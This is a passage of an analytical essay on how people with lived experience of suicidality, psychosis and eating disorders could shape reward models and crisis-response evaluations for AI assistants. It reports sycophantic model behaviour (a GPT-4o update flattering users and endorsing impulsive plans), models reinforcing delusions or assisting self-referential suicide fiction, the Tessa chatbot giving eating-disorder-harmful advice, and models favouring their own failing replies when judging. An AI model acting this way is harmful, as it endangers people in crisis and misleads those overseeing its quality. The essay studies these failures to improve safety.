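*Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* provides a little more evidence. Participants who had received mental health treatment rated the chatbot slightly lower than others on one question. The groups didn't differ clearly on three other questions, including one about how it handled sensitive topics.

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing what lived-experience ratings would look like. The researchers asked people about a past experience of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse, and turned each account into a short anonymous case. GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet then responded to each case, and 111 of the people came back to rate the response to their own. The researchers excluded anyone then in crisis.

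Among the 36 people who had been suicidal or harmed themselves, 86% agreed with the actions the model suggested, but only 64% thought its message would have made them feel understood. On average, they rated the model's empathy 3.8 out of 5 and the relevance of its questions about immediate risk 4.3. So they didn't seem to mind an AI asking direct questions, but they judged the questions as a list and didn't have to answer them. They rated the accuracy of the cases only 3.1 out of 5, so some may have felt misunderstood because of how the researchers had written up their story. Vowels and colleagues didn't ask clinicians to rate the same responses.

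People with lived experience probably disagree with each other at least as much as psychiatrists do. Jafari and colleagues expect that including patients, carers and peer workers would complicate the picture. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, 185 people seeking psychotherapy rated how well chatbots had understood them emotionally. The average rating was near the middle of the scale, but the patients seemed to split into those who felt understood and those who didn't.

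The 70% in the example could hide a similar split. Perhaps two thirds of the group fear the police and choose "acknowledge first" 90% of the time, while the other third choose it 30% of the time because they would talk themselves out of calling. The average is still 70%, so the reward model learns the same preference it would learn from a group in which everybody leans mildly toward "acknowledge first". The developer could distinguish the two groups if it recorded who made each choice and asked each rater about several similar pairs.

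Sometimes a rater doesn't want to choose. In *Collective Voice* (2025), people with eating disorders tried two chatbots, one of which modelled its support on that of people who had recovered. They stated a preference, but many said in interviews that they hadn't meant to rule out the other chatbot. If such a person has to pick A or B, an answer of "both, at different times" gets recorded as a preference for one. *Roleplaying with Structure* let raters declare a draw, which helps a little but doesn't distinguish two good replies from two bad ones.

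### Ways to keep a minority's preference

**Weighting.** The simplest remedy is to count some ratings more than others. For the 2% to balance the 98% in the example, each of their ratings would have to count 49 times. The gap would then be zero, and something irrelevant, such as length, could determine which reply the model scores higher. The estimate would also be much less precise, because 1,000 people weighted this way give about as much information as 78 people weighted equally. Each of the 20 who have been suicidal would account for 2.5% of the total. It is better to recruit more people who have been suicidal than to give extra weight to the few a company already has.

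A developer can also train a **separate reward model** for each group and decide afterwards how to combine them. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. The table adds a third reply to the example, again with invented scores.

| Reply | Raters who have been suicidal | Other raters | Average over the pool | Lower of the two scores |
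|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number first | 0 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Acknowledge first, number in a later reply | 0.85 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Acknowledge, then number, in the same reply | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Averaging over the pool selects "number first", while protecting the worse-off group selects the reply that does both. But the two sets of scores have no common scale. The formula fixes only the gaps between scores within each model, so the developer has to choose each group's zero point. A group whose members answer more consistently will have larger gaps even if they don't care more. Protecting the worst-off group also gives a lot of power to any small group the developer decides to count separately.

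In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced "jury learning", which they tested on judgements about toxic online comments. Their system learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The person using it chooses the jurors, and the system combines their predicted verdicts. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the outcomes changed. An AI company could reserve eight of twelve seats for people who have been suicidal for prompts about suicide, and publish that decision so others can criticise it.

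The method needs many ratings from each person and information about them, which here would include their psychiatric history. The jurors are also only predictions. If just three people with psychosis have rated anything, the prediction for a fourth juror like them will be a guess.

A reward model can also estimate how much opinions vary. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that it should predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, so that developers can see which replies people disagree about. In 2025, Daniel Halpern and colleagues suggested training a set of reward models to match the split in people's preferences, so that if 30% of raters prefer one reply to another, about 30% of the models score it higher.

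Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement among experts as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review. But people also disagree about what caution means here. Some would say it means showing a crisis line number at once, which is what others object to, so knowing that people disagree doesn't settle what the assistant should write. The information is more useful if the developer responds by letting users change a default setting of the kind a specification can provide.

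Jafari and colleagues also suggest that experts declare their clinical approach before they start rating, so that the developer can keep their views separate. Raters with lived experience could similarly describe their experience of seeking help. One might write that she called a helpline and the police came, and another that a helpline volunteer kept him alive. A label like "has been suicidal" would group these two people together.

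**Scoring guides as rewards.** Developers can also have a language model grade each reply against written criteria, without comparing replies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, describes a way to use these grades as training rewards. People can read and dispute the criteria, and a model can apply them to far more replies than a panel could. But the assistant will learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, even when the grader is wrong. The early version of VERA-MH's automated grader gave the top rating 88% of the time, while clinicians gave it 46% of the time, so training on its grades would have done little to improve an assistant.

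These methods don't require many raters with lived experience, but the company has to know which raters have it. A company that asks raters about their mental health has to make the question voluntary, store the answers separately from raters' names, and make sure nobody loses work because of an answer.

### Does rewarding what people like produce flattery?

People tend to like being agreed with, which is a serious objection to all of this. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, analysed a large human preference dataset and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

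In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had released the update after users in a small trial seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

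In a crisis, a flattering assistant might agree with a suicidal man that he has become a burden to his family. But training against flattery can also make an assistant less warm. When Anthropic used real conversations to test its models for sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which it found could seem excessive to users. It had reduced this tendency in Opus, and attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. The low percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, so many may have needed no correction.

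The objection is strongest when people are upset and rating replies addressed to them. It is weaker when a panel of people who have recovered judges replies to somebody else. The panelists aren't trying to win an argument, and some of them know from experience what agreement led to. The objection also applies less to the order of a reply than to its content, since an assistant that acknowledges someone's pain before giving a helpline number hasn't agreed with anything false. But the reward model may still learn to score any warm reply highly, including one that accepts the person's reasons for wanting to die.

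Developers can reduce this risk by choosing which pairs of replies raters compare. If both replies are equally warm and differ only in when the crisis line number appears, raters can't reward warmth by accident. Other pairs should contain two equally warm replies, only one of which confirms a delusion, so that the reward model learns to distinguish kindness from agreement.

The question people are asked also affects the reward. Suppose 60% of people in distress prefer a reply that confirms their fears when asked which reply they like, but a month later only 25% of the same people choose it when asked which they are glad to have received. The learned reward gap between the two replies would be +0.41 from the first answers and −1.10 from the second. Both sets of answers record the preferences of people with lived experience, but they would train assistants to behave in opposite ways. Despite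 the limits of hindsight, the later answers are a better basis for a reward.

How much someone uses an assistant is a poor substitute for asking either question. Participants in *Collective Voice* exchanged more messages with one chatbot than with the other, but the researchers found no significant link between usage and preference. A person may keep writing to an assistant because it helps, because it flatters them or because it never answers their question.

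Clinicians could screen replies before the panel compares them, instead of adding their ratings to the average. They would remove any reply that endorses suicide, confirms a delusion or leaves out help that someone in immediate danger needs. People with lived experience would then choose among the remaining replies, which would differ in order, tone and which question they ask. I think this is the best division of the work, provided that the panel can see what the clinicians removed and object. Otherwise, a clinician who considers any delay in giving a helpline number unsafe could remove every reply that delays it, without anyone who has needed a helpline being asked.

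## Testing whether the model does what participants asked

After training, a developer still has to find out how the new model answers someone in crisis. Sending suicidal people to an untested assistant would be dangerous, so most evaluators use simulated users. They usually work like this:

1. Clinicians or researchers write a profile of an invented person, covering their age, symptoms, level of danger and how openly they talk about it.
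2. A language model plays that person and chats with the assistant, often for ten or twenty turns.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the conversation and marks it against a scoring guide.
4. Clinicians mark a sample of the same conversations, which shows whether the judge agrees with them.

### Transluce's evaluation

In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce published a test of 77 model variants that eight developers had released since May 2024. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between these models and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours.

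GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2–36%, depending on the model. Real users would probably see lower rates, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, some models helped with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the user was writing about themselves. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a model might urge someone to seek support and supply harmful material in the same reply, so a test that only looked for a helpline number would not catch the problem.

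Most evaluators test models through the developer interface rather than consumer apps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the developer interface. Transluce could test older models only through the developer interface, so those models may have behaved differently in the apps.

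More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours. They came from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line. Transluce's announcement credits nobody for lived experience, though some of the experts may have had it.

Real users contributed only data. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. These patterns can show how people in crisis write to a chatbot, but not which reply they would have wanted.

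Half of the 14 behaviours are exploratory, meaning their effect on people in crisis is less clear. People with lived experience could add most to the assessment of these behaviours. Someone who has written stories about suicide with a chatbot, for example, could explain whether it gave them relief or drew them further in. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that during the research a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

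### How realistic the simulated users are

VERA-MH, Spring Health's scoring guide, covers whether the chatbot detects possible suicide risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of being an AI. To validate it, Bentley and colleagues had language models play ten invented people in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

The main automated judge's ratings agreed well with the clinicians' majority rating, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which was slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other. But the four automated judges tested missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that most clinicians rated as potentially harmful.

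The clinicians were less impressed by the simulated users. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users averaged 3.4 for how realistically they presented their problems and 2.9 for how realistically they communicated. They tended to repeat themselves. Spring Health has since given them a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to help.

The simulated users also often failed to follow their profiles. They disclosed their suicidal thoughts as openly as the profile specified in only 36.5% of ratings. In about half of the mismatches, they revealed more than they were meant to. This makes the test easier than it looks, because people who only hint are the hardest to recognise.

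Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, based their 200 invented cases partly on material from people with lived experience. To check realism, they compared the simulated users' language with that of 50 people who had talked to a chatbot called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. However, the original studies of Amanda had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covers only conversations without any risk and can't show whether a simulated suicidal user sounds like a real one.

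People who have turned to a chatbot in a crisis could help check whether simulated conversations are realistic. Researchers could show them short extracts from donated and simulated conversations, and ask which are real and what makes the others seem fake. Clinicians mostly know how patients talk in a consulting room, which may be quite different from how the same people type to a chatbot at night.

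### Whether assistants fail to ask or fail to refer

In Bentley and colleagues' validation of VERA-MH, clinicians marked a chatbot as potentially harmful in 53% of ratings because it did not find out whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and in only 15% because it did not give a specific 24-hour crisis service.

K-Bench shows a similar weakness in a larger group of models. Across 125 combinations of model and settings, scores averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, which includes asking about immediate danger and sources of support. The lowest score for exploring risk was 22.1.

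*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found more problems with referral. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, along with criteria for a good reply to each. Even when models fully recognised the crisis, they missed at least one of the clinicians' recommended resources or safety steps in 35.3% of conversations. But in a sample of 200 of those conversations, 94.5% still offered some route to human help.

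In some of these cases the model had offered help earlier but not in its last reply, and only the last reply is scored. A user who has already refused a helpline twice might prefer not to be offered help again. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't settle whose judgement of the danger should decide what a model does.

None of these tests can show whether the crisis line number should come first, because some real users leave after one reply, while a simulated user leaves only if programmed to. In DistressBench, the user's messages are also fixed in advance. If the assistant asks what happened, the next message may not answer, so the test can't show whether asking helped.

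### Participants' wishes and the scoring guides

The table compares what people wanted in surveys and interviews with the main behaviours that VERA-MH and DistressBench score. DistressBench also has criteria written for individual conversations, which may include some of the missing items.

| What participants wanted | What the tests score | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about uncertainty and limitations | Reminders that the assistant is an AI, and safety disclaimers | Whether it admits that its advice could be wrong |
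| Openness about privacy | Nothing specific | Whether it explains who may read the conversation |
| A question about what kind of help they want | Questions about suicidal thoughts and safety | Whether it asks what they want |
| Acknowledgement, then crisis resources | Support and resources, separately | The order |
| A reply that addresses what they wrote | Warmth, and marks off for robotic or repetitive replies | Whether the person feels understood |
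| Control over who gets involved | Whether it deals with barriers to seeking help | Whether it lets them choose between services |

Honesty about limitations received the highest rating in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, and disclaimers were the models' weakest area in DistressBench. The median model met 8.3% of the disclaimer criteria, while one model met 84.6%. But participants may not have been asking for more disclaimers. Opening every reply with "I am not a therapist" is honest, but it is the kind of stock message that many of them disliked. The clinicians agreed poorly on whether a reply contained an adequate disclaimer.

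Scoring replies against a list of criteria can also favor length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet them. The top-scoring model in DistressBench wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, that model fell from first to seventh. Someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, so a developer that trains its assistant for a high score could make it worse for them.

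The tests also cover only the conversation, so they can't measure whether the person called anyone afterwards, felt ashamed the next morning or avoided the assistant the next time they were suicidal.

Like VERA-MH, the scoring guide in *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) had input from people with lived experience, in this case academics on the team that wrote it. The guide defines harmful, inadequate and good replies to six kinds of crisis, which don't include psychosis or eating disorders. The team used it to test five models on 2,046 single messages and found formulaic replies and poor handling of indirect signs of risk.

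### Tessa and the eating disorders that tests miss

Models do worse when a user's problem looks like an ordinary goal. The company Mpathic tested six leading models on conversations about suicide and eating disorders, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). All six did worse on eating disorders, where they missed signs that users had presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. Mpathic earns money by advising AI companies on such problems, so it has an interest in finding them. Transluce did not test for eating disorders, though it may test for them later.

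Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), had failed in much the same way in 2023. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis had helped develop it as a scripted programme to prevent eating disorders. In a randomised trial of 700 at-risk women, published in 2022, it reduced concerns about weight and shape. The trial didn't test the later generative AI version that the public was using in 2023.

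In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell wrote on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to restrict her eating and weigh herself regularly. She said everything it suggested had contributed to her own eating disorder. The Daily Dot reported that a NEDA official publicly called this a lie, then deleted the comment after Maxwell sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried Tessa too and got similar advice. When NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, it said the chatbot may have given harmful information unrelated to its programme.

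Much of this was standard weight-loss advice. A tester who had never had an eating disorder could easily have rated it harmless, and so could an automated judge whose scoring guide didn't mention it. Maxwell recognised the danger because she had followed such advice herself.

A developer can turn a report like hers into a test that it repeats after every update. In the test, a simulated user mentions an eating disorder and then asks for healthy ways to lose weight. This would catch the same failure if it happened again, but finding new, unexpected failures still takes people who know what to look for.

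### Language models in place of people with lived experience

If a language model can play a suicidal user, a developer might also use it to judge the replies as that user, or to simulate an advisory board. This would spare real people from reading one bad reply after another. The developer would not need to assess participants' capacity to consent, obtain their consent or plan for emergencies, and could get thousands of opinions overnight.

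NHS Golden Jubilee, a Scottish hospital, has tried AI-simulated patient panels for medical research. Patient involvement coordinators rated the AI's feedback about as relevant and valuable as that of human panels, according to the health technology site HTN (2025). The hospital's director of research said the method was meant to widen access to such input, not to replace people. The coordinators judged how useful the feedback was, so their ratings don't show that real patients would have agreed with it.

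A model's answers about crisis come from text that other people wrote and from its own training, not from experience. It can generate a story about police arriving at someone's door after they called a helpline, but that story doesn't show developers how many users this has happened to. The model may also give a sensible average answer where real people are sharply divided, as they were about being connected to a human immediately.

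Some evidence suggests that AI summaries lose this kind of detail. *Lost in translation* (2026), by the health charity Picker, compared four AI systems' accounts of a national survey of hospital patients in England with the survey itself. The systems mostly got the headline results right, but they were more likely to reinterpret findings on inequalities and patients' own words.

Models are also biased when they judge their own replies. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had failed one of the clinicians' criteria, alongside another reply that met it. When the two were of similar length, the models preferred their own 92.8% of the time. A company that used its model in place of the panel could therefore confirm what the model already does.

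Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, warn that researchers learn much less when they use chatbots instead of human collaborators, or even alongside them. They take this point from the AI writer Ethan Mollick, not from their own experiment. They offer a checklist for using AI in patient involvement while preserving patients' voices and roles, and don't call for a ban.

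For crisis replies, developers could reasonably let models play users but have people judge what users want. A developer that also wants simulated opinions should first test them against real ones. It could have a model predict how several hundred people with lived experience would rank a set of replies, then compare the predictions with the participants' actual rankings. For each condition, the model should reproduce participants' disagreements as well as their average ranking. Even if it succeeded, the result would apply only to questions someone had already thought to ask.

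### A study of whether the input transfers

An assistant trained on participants' advice could pass every automated test, and other people who have experienced a mental health crisis could still dislike it. To find out whether the advice helped, a company would need to train otherwise identical models with and without it, then show their responses to people with similar experience who didn't give the advice.

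Suppose a developer starts with one model and trains three versions of it.

| Version | Extra training data on crisis replies |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | 2,000 comparisons by people with lived experience |
| C | 2,000 comparisons of the same replies by clinicians |

Version C is needed because B might beat A only because it had more training on crises. If B also beats C, the difference comes from who made the comparisons.

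All three versions would then answer messages not used in training. Clinicians would check the replies for danger without knowing which version produced them, and the developer would report how many of each version's replies failed. New participants with lived experience would see the safe replies in unlabelled pairs, in random order, and choose the reply in each pair they would rather have received. They would choose again a month later to show whether their preferences last.

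The study would not need to be very large. If new participants prefer B's reply to C's 60% of the time, about 194 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the developer would need more, perhaps 550 comparisons from 55 people who each judge ten pairs. It should recruit that many people for each of three groups, those with experience of suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, because an overall result could hide a group that preferred C.

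The developer should also ask the people who gave the original input whether version B does what they meant, which would help to explain a failure. If they recognise their wishes in B but the new participants don't like it, the wishes were probably too personal to apply to others. If they don't recognise their wishes, the training lost or distorted them.

Imagining receiving a reply is different from receiving it in a crisis. If B did well, the next step would be a trial that measured whether users contacted anyone and how they felt later. Users would agree to the trial in advance, and human help would be available.

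No company or university appears to have published a study like this. The closest is probably Anthropic's 2023 experiment with rules from the American public, which also compared models trained with and without outside input. But it did not recruit people for their experience of crisis or ask them to compare the two models' replies to someone who was suicidal.
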